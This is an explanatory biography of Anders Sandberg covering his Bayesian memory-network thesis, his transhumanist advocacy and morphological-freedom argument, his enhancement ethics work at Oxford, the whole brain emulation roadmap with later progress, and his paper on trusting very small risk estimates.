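# Anders Sandberg's career: from neural network models of memory to the Future of Humanity Institute and the Institute for Futures Studies

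## Education in Stockholm and the doctoral work on memory, 1991 to 2003

Anders Sandberg (born 1972) is a Swedish researcher who works on the very long-term future, technologies that could change the human condition, and improbable risks with very large consequences. He trained as a computer scientist in Stockholm and received his doctorate in 2003 for a thesis on neural network models of memory. As a student he was also active in transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits. After working as science producer for a travelling exhibition about the brain, he moved to the University of Oxford in 2006 and spent most of the next eighteen years at its Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which closed in April 2024. There he worked on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. He also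 co-wrote a roadmap for whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain's functional structure into software that would behave as the brain does. He now works at the Institute for Futures Studies (IFFS) in Stockholm.

### The degrees and the department

Sandberg began his studies in 1991. His master's thesis, "Gesture Recognition Using Neural Networks", dates from 1997. He went straight on to a doctorate, which he completed in 2003 with the thesis "Bayesian Attractor Neural Network Models of Memory". Anders Lansner, head of a Stockholm research group called Studies of Artificial Neural Systems (SANS), supervised both theses.

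Accounts differ on where Sandberg took his doctorate and in what field. His profiles at IFFS and the University of Oxford both give a PhD in computer science from Stockholm University, but the thesis carries a report number from the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH), a separate institution. The likely explanation is that the two shared a department. Sandberg's *Anders Work Page* lists the thesis as "Nada 2003", and NADA was the department of numerical analysis and computer science. *A study of interacting Bayesian recurrent neural networks with incremental learning*, by Christopher Johansson, a master's student in Lansner's group, places NADA at KTH. *Synaptic and nonsynaptic plasticity approximating probabilistic inference* (Tully, Hennig and Lansner, 2014) lists a department of the same name under Stockholm University. So a student could work in a KTH group and graduate from the university.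 The degree is in computer science, though "computational neuroscience" fairly describes his research for it.

By the summer of 1997, Sandberg was working on the question behind his thesis. Someone on a mailing list asked whether people who lived for centuries would run out of memory. Sandberg (1997) replied, in *Re: Long-term memory loss in immortals*, that he was studying how the brain controls its plasticity so that new memories erase old ones neither too fast nor too slowly. In August, in *Re: types of longterm memory*, he described a theory by the psychologist James McClelland and colleagues that the hippocampus learns fast, stores recent experience and replays it to the cortex, which learns slowly and gradually takes over the memories. Sandberg called the fast store "the sketchbook of the brain". In his doctoral project, he worked with a brain-imaging group at the Karolinska Hospital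 to model this division of labour.

Such a model needs memory systems that learn and forget at different speeds, but the standard network model of memory could not forget gradually.

### Why an overloaded network loses everything

That standard model was the attractor network, a neural network whose activity settles into stored patterns, so that a partial cue recalls a whole memory. In a network of 100 units, each connected to all the others, a memory is a pattern of active and inactive units. A Hebbian learning rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, stores the pattern by strengthening the connections between units that are active together. When the experimenter later switches on part of the pattern, the active units excite the rest of it, units that receive little excitation switch off, and after some rounds the activity stops changing. Researchers often picture this process as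 a landscape in which each memory is a basin, the cue is a starting point on the slope, and recall is the slide to the bottom.

All the memories share the same connections, so they can interfere with one another. In the version that the physicist John Hopfield popularized in 1982, every pattern adds an equal amount to the weights. When the network receives a cue, the contributions of all the other patterns act as noise. This noise grows with each pattern stored, while the signal from the right pattern stays the same size. Since old and new patterns are equally strong, they all become impossible to recall at about the same time. Johansson puts the limit at roughly 0.14 patterns per unit, or 14 for a network of 100 units. Beyond that limit, the network undergoes catastrophic forgetting, which Sandberg described as a sudden collapse from a fairly "lucid" network to a "senile" one.

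Before Sandberg started, Hopfield had proposed one remedy for catastrophic forgetting, which was to clip each weight at a fixed maximum. This produces a palimpsest memory, which has limited capacity and gradually overwrites old items with new ones. Even at the best clipping level, capacity drops to about 0.05 patterns per unit. If the maximum is too high, catastrophic forgetting returns, and if it is too low, the network retains only the latest pattern.

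### The incremental Bayesian rule

Lansner and Örjan Ekeberg, a colleague in SANS, had introduced another kind of network in the late 1980s, the Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Network (BCPNN). Its connection strengths depend on how often units are active together. Sandberg, Lansner, Karl Magnus Petersson and Ekeberg gave it a way to forget, first in *A palimpsest memory based on an incremental Bayesian learning rule* (2000) and then at greater length in *A Bayesian attractor network with incremental learning* (2002).

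The derivation starts from classification. Suppose one unit stands for "animal" and others for observed features such as a shape, a colour or a size. If the features are independent of one another, Bayes' rule gives the probability of the class $y$ as its prior probability times one factor per feature:

$$P(y \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = P(y)\prod_i \frac{P(x_i, y)}{P(x_i)\,P(y)}$$

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and adding up weighted inputs is what an artificial neuron does anyway. So the terms of the sum can serve directly as the unit's bias and its connection weights:

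$$\beta_j = \log P_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \log \frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

Here $P_j$ is the fraction of the time that unit $j$ is active, and $P_{ij}$ is the fraction that units $i$ and $j$ are active together. The bias reflects how likely the unit is to be active before any evidence comes in. The weight measures how far the pair's joint activity exceeds chance.

If two units are each active 10% of the time, they would be active together 1% of the time by chance. If they are active together 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.05/(0.1 × 0.1) = 5 and its natural logarithm is about 1.6, so activity in one unit supports activity in the other. Independent units have a ratio of 1 and a log weight of 0, which is the same as no connection. A pair that is active together less often than chance gets a negative weight.

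One could obtain these probabilities by counting over a finished list of patterns. Sandberg and his co-authors used running estimates instead, which drift toward whatever the units are doing now. In the simplified notation of Zhang, Herman and Chao (2026), in *Neural noise enables accurate internal simulation of rare events*, with $o$ for a unit's current activity, the estimates follow

$$\tau \frac{dP_j}{dt} = o_j - P_j, \qquad \tau \frac{dP_{ij}}{dt} = o_i o_j - P_{ij}$$

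The time constant $\tau$ sets how far back the averaging reaches, and the averaging itself produces forgetting. Suppose the two units in the example stay as active as before but now coincide only by chance. The joint estimate then falls from 0.05 toward 0.01, and after a time $t$ it is $0.01 + 0.04e^{-t/\tau}$. After one time constant, the ratio is about 2.5 and the log weight is 0.9. After three time constants, they are 1.2 and 0.18, and the association has nearly gone, which takes three hours if $\tau$ is an hour or three years if it is a year.

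This is also why the network avoids the collapse. An average of activity stays bounded however many patterns arrive, and each old pattern's contribution shrinks exponentially as new ones come in, so the noise from past memories levels off.

A working version also needs hypercolumns, which are groups of units that represent the alternative values of one feature, such as blue, yellow or pink. The activities within each group must sum to one. A small background rate is also needed to avoid taking the logarithm of zero and to return the ratio for a long-silent pair to 1. In Johansson's account of the rule, the weight is the ratio itself, and the logarithm is applied when a unit adds up its inputs. Later papers include the logarithm in the weight.

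### What the simulations found

The 2000 paper reported that the network did not suffer catastrophic forgetting, that its capacity depended on the time constant, and that retrieval favoured recent patterns. The 2002 paper added that the network settled faster on newer patterns than on older ones.

Johansson used the new rule with similar settings for his thesis work in the autumn of 2000, and thanked Sandberg for explaining everything he had asked about. His main network had 100 units in ten hypercolumns, with one active unit in each hypercolumn. He presented each pattern for one unit of time, then cued the network with a copy in which he had altered two hypercolumns, and accepted the recall if at most one was wrong. The network held at most about 60 patterns. With a time constant of 200, it could learn a whole set of 50. He also tested a fast network, setting its time constant to 2 so that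 it would hold about the ten latest patterns, and it performed the same with lists of 50 and 100. With a time constant of 2,000, the network learned too slowly to form proper basins, and it recalled only about 30% after a list of 100, which was well over its capacity.

Comparing 60 patterns with Hopfield's 14 somewhat overstates the Bayesian rule's advantage. Only ten of Johansson's 100 units were active in each pattern, and a network can store more of these sparse patterns because each carries less information.

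The group also tried to reproduce findings from psychology. In *On forgetful attractor network memories*, Lansner, Sandberg and Petersson varied a "print-now" signal that controls when the network learns. This replicated the von Restorff effect, people's tendency to remember the odd item in a list better than its neighbours.

The most ambitious application came in 2003, when Sandberg, Jesper Tegnér and Lansner published "A Working Memory Model Based on Fast Learning". Working memory holds a telephone number while one dials it. Lansner, Fiebig and Herman (2023) recount in *Hebbian fast plasticity and working memory* that most theories since at least the mid-1990s had assumed that neurons keep an item in mind by continuing to fire. In the 2003 model, very fast Hebbian learning instead stores the item in the connections between neurons, where it stays until it fades or newer items overwrite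 it. The model showed recency, the advantage people have in recalling the last items on a list, but it did not address primacy, the similar advantage for the first items.

The idea has held up fairly well. Lansner and colleagues write that over the past decade researchers have increasingly doubted that sustained firing maintains working memory, and have turned toward fast changes in synapses. Many of the newer models use a non-Hebbian mechanism, in which a recently used synapse transmits more strongly for a while. This can maintain an existing memory but has trouble storing a new association, which a Hebbian rule does easily. *A Spiking Working Memory Model Based on Hebbian Short-Term Potentiation*, a 2017 paper from Lansner's circle, implemented the Hebbian version in simulated spiking neurons and reproduced features of how people recall word lists.

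How closely these networks resemble cortex is much less certain. A BCPNN unit can excite some units and inhibit others, which a single real neuron does not do. The group therefore interpreted each unit as a column of cells. Fiebig and Lansner (2014) use an estimate of about 100 neurons per column in *Memory consolidation from seconds to weeks*. Johansson noted that the existence of such columns was "highly debated". In his simulations the experimenter also switched learning off during recall, which some mechanism in the brain would have to do. KTH (2008) called BCPNN both an abstract learning model and a working hypothesis about cortex, which seems about right.

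Sandberg was cautious about this from the start. In 1997 he wrote that nobody knew which kind of network the brain most resembles, and he expected gradual forgetting mainly because no one had yet shown catastrophic forgetting in people. He guessed that a 500-year-old would remember recent decades fairly clearly and distant eras vaguely, though childhood memories might be an exception. In a palimpsest memory with a single time constant, childhood memories would fade like any others.

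### Later uses of the rule

Fiebig and Lansner built something close to the sketchbook theory of 1997. They linked three networks that use Sandberg's rule: 50 prefrontal units with a time constant of three minutes, 250 hippocampal units with three hours, and 500 cortical units with six days. Each network replays its contents to the next. When they disabled the hippocampal network, the system showed both kinds of amnesia seen in patients, losing recent memories and failing to form lasting new ones. Fiebig and Lansner estimated the time constants rather than measuring them. Tully and colleagues adapted the rule to spiking neurons, crediting Sandberg's work for the incremental estimates. They replaced the single running average with a chain of three and added a dopamine-like signal that sets the rate of learning.

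Engineers have also worked with the Bayesian confidence propagation neural network (BCPNN). *A Reconfigurable Stream-Based FPGA Accelerator for Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Networks* (2025) describes a hardware accelerator for it, and *Dynamic Heuristic Neuromorphic Solver for the Edge User Allocation Problem* (2026) uses small BCPNN modules to assign users to nearby servers.

The best test of the weight formula so far, also from 2026, is *Benchmarking local Hebbian learning rules for memory storage and prototype extraction* by Lansner, Knoblauch and colleagues, which compared seven learning rules in the same networks. The BCPNN rule stored about three times as many patterns as the plain Hebb rule. In one standard condition, it stored 0.52 bits per connection, compared with 0.16 for the Hebb rule. Only a related Bayesian rule matched it. Those two rules come from Lansner and Knoblauch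 themselves, though the margin is too large for that to matter much. The BCPNN rule did worse when the network had to reconstruct a prototype from distorted examples and the data were correlated. Lansner and colleagues also showed each pattern once and used simple counts, so nothing faded and the results do not test the gradual forgetting that Sandberg's papers had added.

Zhang and colleagues used running estimates when they trained a BCPNN on a sequence of common and rare events. They then removed the input and let the network replay what it had learned. Without noise, the replay fell into loops, and rare events came up too often or not at all. According to the formulas, a single coincidence can exceed chance and produce a very strong weight, but a rarely active unit also has a very low bias, which can outweigh that weight and keep the event from being replayed. Moderate random fluctuations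 in the units' activity brought the rare events back to nearly their true frequency, while stronger noise overwhelmed what the network had learned. Zhang and colleagues suggest that something similar may go wrong in Parkinson's disease, but they have not yet tested this prediction in patients.

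## Swedish transhumanism and the ethics of human enhancement

While Sandberg was building neural network models of memory, he was becoming a familiar name among transhumanists online. He kept a large web collection of transhumanist resources, which his profile on the site I Am Transhuman describes as a hub for people discovering the movement in the 1990s and perhaps his most important contribution to it. Outside the movement, Voice of the Shuttle's *Science, Technology, & Culture*, a web guide from the English department at the University of California, Santa Barbara, listed the collection as a "remarkable page of futurist science speculation".

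Much of the movement's activity took place on mailing lists, especially the one run by the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Morrow founded in California in 1992. Sandberg later recalled that people there were already arguing about AI that improves itself. In *A history of transhumanist thought*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) remembers him as one of the more thoughtful regulars and calls him a "walking encyclopedia". Sandberg contributed to the Transhumanist FAQ, which Bostrom wrote with material from several others, and co-wrote *The Transhumanist Declaration* with 21 others to set out the movement's basic principles (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998). He also influenced Bostrom's definition of transhumanism. In April 1998, Sandberg defined it as the view that rational means can improve the human condition beyond its current stage in a life-affirming way. Bostrom (1998)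 quoted this in *Transhumanist Declaration* and then rewrote his own one-sentence definition to include "rational methods".

Sandberg's I Am Transhuman profile says he also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association that year, but Bostrom's history names only Bostrom and David Pearce as founders. Perhaps the profile also counts the people who worked on the founding documents.

### The Swedish association and Eudoxa

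Sandberg chaired the Swedish Transhumanist Association from 1996 to 2000, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Anders Sandberg*. In a message of September 1999, he wrote that the association grew out of a mailing list run by Felix Ungman. People heard of the list through friends, a society for young scientists or the web, and in 1996 they turned it into a nonprofit association. Sandberg (1996), in *A new year, a new era*, announced it as Transhumanistiska Föreningen Aleph and said its purpose was to promote transhumanism in public debate.

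The members held social meetings, courses and seminars, and compiled a handbook of original Swedish texts and translations from English. They hosted the movement's TransVision conference in Stockholm in 1999. That August, another list member called the association the most advanced of its kind in Europe, and Sandberg replied that it had so far had "no competition".

Relying on volunteers kept Aleph's costs down but slowed its progress, so in his message of September 1999 Sandberg described a plan to turn it into a separate, for-profit "mini-think tank" where members could earn money by writing and teaching. Eudoxa, the think tank he co-founded in 2000, seems to be that plan under another name. By June 2001 his colleague Waldemar Ingdahl (2001), in *Back in da hood*, had declared the old association "dead and buried" and added "Good riddance". He wrote that Eudoxa had replaced it and that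 Eudoxa's people had already published magazine articles and spoken at Swedish Army conferences.

In January 2002, Sandberg described Eudoxa as an attempt to bring transhumanist ideas into the mainstream: "transhumanism in suits and ties works!" He gave Ingdahl and the others about 75% of the credit for it. He called himself a liberal in the European sense. Eudoxa's members avoided the word "transhumanist" in public debate because he thought it was becoming a liability, and he expected to stop applying it to himself by the end of the year. If he did stop, he later resumed, since the I Am Transhuman profile dates from his time as a senior researcher at Oxford.

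Eudoxa stayed small. Allern and Pollack (2016), in *Swedish Advocacy Think Tanks as News Sources and Agenda-Setters*, place it among four small liberal think tanks with limited activities. They also report that it presents itself as a representative of transhumanism, so the early caution about the word had evidently faded. Ingdahl (2018), in *Transhumanism in Sweden*, concluded that the informal groups seem to take few resources to maintain but lose the interest of their most able participants.

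Sandberg also helped found Orion's Arm, a collaborative science-fiction project whose contributors describe a civilization thousands of years in the future. The project had begun by September 2001, the date of its encyclopedia entry *Sandberg, Anders*, which describes a fictional version of him. In the entry, a group of people living in orbit elect a copy of an artificial "Anders Persona" as their chief. Observers think the election is a joke, but the group's members insist they are serious.

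### The argument for morphological freedom

In June 2001 Sandberg spoke at the TransVision conference in Berlin. He had lectured there in earlier years on how people might modify their bodies, and this time he explained why they should be free to do so. Max More had used the term "morphological freedom" for the ability to alter one's body through technology. In *Morphological Freedom*, Sandberg (2001) argued that this freedom is a right and derived it from rights that most people already accept.

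Sandberg starts with the right to life, without which other rights are worthless, and the right to seek happiness, without which life has little point. To survive, people must be able to act in their own interest. They also differ about what happiness is and how to reach it, so they need the freedom to try different things. But this freedom means little if others control their bodies, because anyone who can threaten people's bodies can force them to obey. People must therefore have a right to their own bodies. If someone's happiness requires a bodily change, such as dyed hair or a change of sex, then freedom and the right to one's body together imply a right to make that change. He applies the same reasoning to the brain. Thinking depends on brain activity, so anyone who prevents changes to the brain also prevents certain thoughts.

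This is a negative right, meaning that others must not interfere but need not help. If Sandberg wants green skin, nobody may stop him and nobody has to pay for it. The same right protects people who want no change at all, and he thought this protection was the most compelling reason to accept the right. His example is a health official who wants to save money by curing disabled people. Many would welcome a cure, but others have built their lives and self-image around their disability, and for them a compulsory cure would be a deep violation. Sandberg argued that a ban on forced treatment would not be enough, because the official could still denounce those who refuse as irresponsible and a waste of public money. They would also need legal protection against discrimination and a public ethic of tolerance. In August 2001 he wrote that some self-described transhumanists had angered disabled people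 by rejecting this right to remain disabled, and that the movement could gain valuable allies by accepting it.

Sandberg confined his derivation to informed, consenting adults, setting aside embryos and people whose mental illness affects their consent. This limits how far it answers Sarah Sloat, who objects in *Why Morphological Freedom Is a Fantasy* that an absolute freedom to modify oneself could endanger future generations. Genetic changes that pass to children affect people who never consented. A critic in *The New Atlantis* saw morphological freedom as an attempt to push modern liberalism to its logical extreme. Sandberg would probably have accepted part of that description, as he drew openly on libertarian theories of rights. Others feared that only the rich would benefit. Sandberg replied that technologies get cheaper and spread faster than human generations pass, but that forecast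 could be wrong for any particular treatment.

The most damaging objection comes from people who share Sandberg's concern for disabled people. According to Sandberg's (2019) summary in *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, Gregor Wolbring and Dale Carrico both find a negative right too weak. Wolbring argues that the people with the greatest abilities tend to set the standard for everyone, and that a right to be left alone does not help those who fall below it. Carrico argues that real consent has preconditions, including trustworthy information, universal healthcare and a guaranteed income. Someone who accepts an implant to keep a job has formally consented, but may have had little choice.

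Sandberg replies that this is mostly the familiar dispute between liberals and social democrats over how to share resources, and that his critics do not really disagree with him about what morphological freedom is. He points out that they want a stronger right than his, since they think society should support bodily change as well as permit it. He adds that richer societies can afford to turn luxuries into rights.

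That is a fair account of where the two sides differ, but it does not fully answer Carrico. In 2001 Sandberg thought that an official could wrong disabled people by pressuring them, even without forcing them. If pressure from an official can undermine a choice, pressure from poverty presumably can too, and a right to non-interference does not remove that pressure. Sandberg could still argue that the duty to relieve poverty comes from compassion or justice rather than morphological freedom, though either basis would support most of the policies Carrico wants.

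The 2019 chapter is also more cautious about limits. Sandberg accepts that a right alone does not determine which modifications go too far, and that the answer depends on what justifies the right. A right based on autonomy does not cover changes that destroy autonomy, and one based on a person's interests rarely covers a permanent reduction in intelligence. For risky self-experiments, he suggests asking whether the person would still want the procedure if a doctor offered to do it with full pain relief. Someone who wants a new ability would gladly accept, while someone who wants the pain itself would have little reason to.

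### From a brain exhibition to Oxford

After his doctorate, Sandberg worked as science producer for "Se hjärnan!" ("Behold the Brain!"), an exhibition organized by Swedish Travelling Exhibitions, the Swedish Research Council and the Knowledge Foundation. His Oxford CV dates the job to 2004 and 2005, while his page at IFFS seems to give 2003 to 2006. The exhibition began touring Sweden in 2005. The Lifeboat Foundation's profile gives 2006 as the end of the tour and The Conversation gives 2007, possibly because the Lifeboat profile was written during the tour.

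In 2006 he joined the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics at Oxford to work on ENHANCE, an EU project on the ethics and social effects of human enhancement, the use of medicine or technology to raise abilities above the normal level. The Oxford team studied cognitive enhancement, which suited his six years of experience modelling memory. He also handled the project's public outreach and online presence, according to the University of Oxford's *Dr Anders Sandberg*. In 2007 he moved to a post at FHI, which was a partner in the project and shared offices with the Uehiro Centre.

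In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) calls ENHANCE the institute's first major project. FHI then had only three salaried researchers besides its director, Bostrom, and they used the project to produce what the funders required and to pursue the questions that interested them most. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote an overview of cognitive enhancement, and Sandberg and Matthew Liao examined the ethics of altering memories.

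### Why evolution has not already done it

All this work raised the practical question of how to tell in advance whether an enhancement will do more good than harm. The human body is very complicated, and evolution has had a long time to adjust it, so a drug that seems to improve one function may well damage another. But people regularly improve on nature, as with vaccines and contraceptives.

In "The Wisdom of Nature" (2009), Bostrom and Sandberg proposed a rule of thumb for sorting promising interventions from suspicious ones. The rule, which they called the evolutionary optimality challenge, is to ask why humans have not already evolved a change if it would be such an improvement. They described three kinds of good answer.

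- **Changed trade-offs.** Evolution struck a balance that suited ancestral conditions, and conditions have since changed.
- **Value discordance.** Evolution favours whatever spreads genes, which may not be what people want for themselves or for society.
- **Evolutionary restrictions.** Evolution could not produce the trait, had no path to it through small useful steps, or has not had enough time.

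If one of these answers fits, there is some reason to hope the intervention will work. Otherwise, it probably has a hidden drawback.

A hypothetical drug might improve memory by making the brain use 10% more energy. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the energy the body needs at rest. For someone who burns 1,600 kilocalories a day at rest, that is 320 kilocalories, and the drug would add 32. Over a year, the addition would be nearly 12,000 kilocalories, or about six days' food. That could have been a serious burden for a forager who often went hungry, but it is trivial for someone with a full refrigerator. Changed trade-offs therefore offer a good answer to the question of why humans did not already evolve this improvement. The answer is stronger because memory for written and abstract material is also far more useful in modern life than it was in foraging.

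But energy may not be the only reason that human memory is limited. In the networks Sandberg studied for his thesis, a longer time constant slows both forgetting and learning. If the brain works similarly and the drug acts by slowing forgetting, it would also slow learning, even when food is plentiful. The challenge would then give researchers a reason to check in a trial whether people on the drug get worse at learning new things.

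A drug that dulls memories might need a different answer. Vivid memories of danger help an animal survive, but they can make a person miserable for decades. Someone who wants to dull them values well-being over reproductive success, which is a case of value discordance. For an implant that records events exactly, the answer would be that evolution had no way to build one.

The heuristic's weakness is that it depends on guesses about past selection. People are good at inventing evolutionary explanations, and an enthusiast can nearly always think of a reason why an old trade-off no longer applies. The heuristic is better for choosing which interventions to test than for showing that any of them is safe.

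### Love drugs and FHI's change of subject

Sandberg and Julian Savulescu, the philosopher who directed the Uehiro Centre, extended the enhancement debate to love. Neuroscientists had begun to trace the chemistry of pair bonding, which suggested that drugs might one day strengthen or weaken romantic attachment. Savulescu and Sandberg published "Neuroenhancement of Love and Marriage" in 2008. In a 2013 paper on "anti-love biotechnology," they and Brian Earp, another Oxford researcher, considered the opposite case, using drugs to help someone get over a relationship.

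Love is hard to fit into an ethics based on individual choice, because a drug that changes one partner's feelings also changes the other partner's life. The subject also revived Sandberg's 2001 worry about coercion. In 2014, Earp, Sandberg and Savulescu warned that high-tech "conversion" therapy could be used to oppress sexual minorities.

By then FHI had largely moved on. Sandberg writes in his history of the institute that the work on cognitive enhancement began to wind down by 2010. The academic debate had settled into fairly fixed positions, so another paper was unlikely to change much. More importantly, enhancement seemed likely to have only a minor effect over the coming years compared with global catastrophes and AI. FHI's researchers also preferred to start work on neglected subjects and leave them to others once a field existed, as it now did for enhancement ethics.

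Sandberg still wrote about the subject from time to time. In 2017 he and João Fabiano modelled how drugs for moral enhancement might affect a society's stability, and in 2018 he co-wrote a paper with Savulescu and others on "brainjacking", in which an attacker takes control of someone's brain implant.

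## Research at the Future of Humanity Institute, 2006 to 2024

FHI was a research group in Oxford's philosophy faculty. Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, with money from the philanthropist James Martin, to study large questions about humanity's future. Sandberg joined it through the ENHANCE project, but most of his work there concerned future technologies, global catastrophes and how to reason about events for which there are almost no data.

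Sandberg's Oxford CV lists him as James Martin Research Fellow at FHI from 2007. In 2013 he also became senior researcher in a collaboration with the reinsurance company Amlin. Insurers rely on the same few models of catastrophe risk, and Amlin wanted to know whether a mistake in those models could hurt the whole industry at once. The project produced a scoring system for this systemic risk in 2015. Sandberg later judged the work useful but not a natural fit for FHI, which passed it to another Oxford institute.

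Sandberg became a senior fellow of both FHI and the Oxford Martin School in 2016. In 2017 he held a distinguished chair in Gothenburg, where he led a programme on existential risk at Chalmers University. "Long-term trajectories of human civilization", a joint paper from the programme, reviews the case for judging the future by the whole path a civilization takes. He wrote it with Seth Baum, Stuart Armstrong and the mathematician Olle Häggström, among others.

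### The whole brain emulation roadmap

In May 2007 FHI invited neuroscientists, microscopy specialists, computer scientists and nanotechnologists to Oxford for two days to discuss what it would take to copy a human brain into software. They left ethics and personal identity for a later discussion. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) combined an earlier white paper with the participants' suggestions.

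They distinguished emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write just as the diarist did, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either contain the memory or report that it was missing.

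Technicians would first preserve a brain chemically, cut it into thin sections and image them with an electron microscope at a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software would then turn the images into a model by aligning the sections, tracing each cell through them, finding the synapses and estimating how each one behaves. The raw images of a human brain would fill about a billion terabytes, but a fairly detailed model would need only about 10,000 terabytes. Finally, a computer would simulate the model, updating its neurons and synapses from moment to moment.

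The simulated brain would also need a body and surroundings, because movement depends on constant feedback from the senses. Sandberg and Bostrom did not expect providing them to be a major obstacle. They cited simulations of lampreys and stick insects by Örjan Ekeberg, Sandberg's co-author on the Bayesian learning rule.

The builders of a brain emulation would need to know only the brain's parts, their connections and the local rules by which one state leads to the next. They would not have to understand how the brain produces thought. This works only if there is a scale below which the details stop mattering, a property Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation. Computers have it. A programmer can emulate an old computer without modelling the currents in its chips, since only the bits affect the result. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that emulation may be infeasible if brains lack scale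 separation.

### Levels of detail and computing estimates

The roadmap has eleven levels of detail, adapted from a list by workshop participant John Fiala. Level 1 consists of abstract modules like those of classic AI programs, and level 11 includes quantum interactions between molecules. The networks in Sandberg's thesis would belong at about level 3. In an informal poll, most participants thought emulation would need a level of detail between levels 4 and 6.

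For each level, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how many operations per second simulating a human brain in real time would require. They then asked when a million dollars would buy a computer that fast. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times cheaper for the same performance every 6.4 years, and supercomputers every 3.7 years, so each level has two dates, one for each type of computer.

| Level | What the model includes | Operations per second | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers |
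|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | $10^{15}$ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Firing of single neurons, changing synapses | $10^{18}$ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Also voltages, currents and ion channels | $10^{22}$ | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites | $10^{25}$ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 10 | Single molecules | $10^{43}$ | 2201 | 2111 |

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is detailed enough. The supercomputer trend supports that date, but the slower trend does so only if the project spent a billion dollars instead of a million, which moves the estimate from 2068 to 2049. The supercomputer trend proved too optimistic, since no supercomputer at any price reached $10^{18}$ operations per second on the standard benchmark until 2022.

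The row for level 4 also seems to contain an error. The roadmap's assumptions of $10^{15}$ connections, ten operations per connection and a thousand steps per second give $10^{19}$ operations per second, not $10^{18}$. Correcting this delays the projected date for emulation at that level by four to six years, which is small compared with the uncertainty about which level is needed.

### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

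Brain mapping has improved greatly since 2008. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original map of the roundworm *C. elegans* and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, largely because AI now does much of the tracing. Researchers now have complete wiring diagrams of several adult fruit flies.

Mapping a mammal's brain is still very expensive. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain of 70 million neurons would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that having people correct the tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain of 100 billion neurons would cost $10 trillion, so the price has to fall much further.

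Recording what neurons do has proved harder than mapping them. No one has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected computing power and money for scanning to be the most likely constraints on large emulations. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the more fundamental problem is a shortage of data, because researchers cannot yet infer how a neuron behaves from its structure. The roadmap had already listed that inference among its main uncertainties. Sandberg called the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* the most useful quantitative update to the roadmap that he had seen.

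In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems presented a simulated fruit fly that walks and grooms itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a model of 139,255 neurons and roughly fifty million synapses, connected to a simulated body. The neurons add up their inputs and fire at a threshold, which puts the model at about level 4. But the model has no rule for changing synapses in response to activity, the subject of Sandberg's doctoral work, so the fly cannot form memories. It therefore does not meet Sandberg and Bostrom's requirement that an insect emulation be able to learn.

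A new map of a male fly's nervous system prompted many online demonstrations in September 2026, including flies that seemed to play video games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, pointed out that nobody had uploaded a fly and that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not link sensation to movement in a full loop. Tuthill (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, reports a more worrying result. He and three colleagues connected a worm's wiring diagram to a fly's simulated body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The simulated fly walked very realistically, although the combination makes no biological sense.

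Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence that a brain model is right. A better test, described in the roadmap, is to train an animal before scanning it and see whether the emulation remembers the training. No one can do that yet, even with a fly. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away, which is compatible with the roadmap's mid-century date but could easily mean much later.

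### When the safety argument may be wrong

An error of a factor of ten could matter much more in a calculation meant to show that a machine will not destroy the Earth than in a rough forecast. In 2008, as physicists prepared to start the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, some critics feared that it would produce a black hole or a form of matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself. Physicists had published calculations that put such risks extremely low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) asked in *Probing the Improbable* how far anyone should trust such small estimates. Toby Ord is a philosopher who later wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, and Rafaela Hillerbrand was a colleague at FHI whose work on scale separation the roadmap had used.

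Their answer starts from the fact that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the event that the argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A)$$

Suppose the report puts the disaster at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does. The total is

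$$0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$$

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals do, and many flawed papers never lead to a retraction. To make the chance easier to estimate, they divide an argument into its background theory $T$, the model $M$ built from it and the calculations $C$:

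$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C)$$

Each part has failed in serious work. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric.

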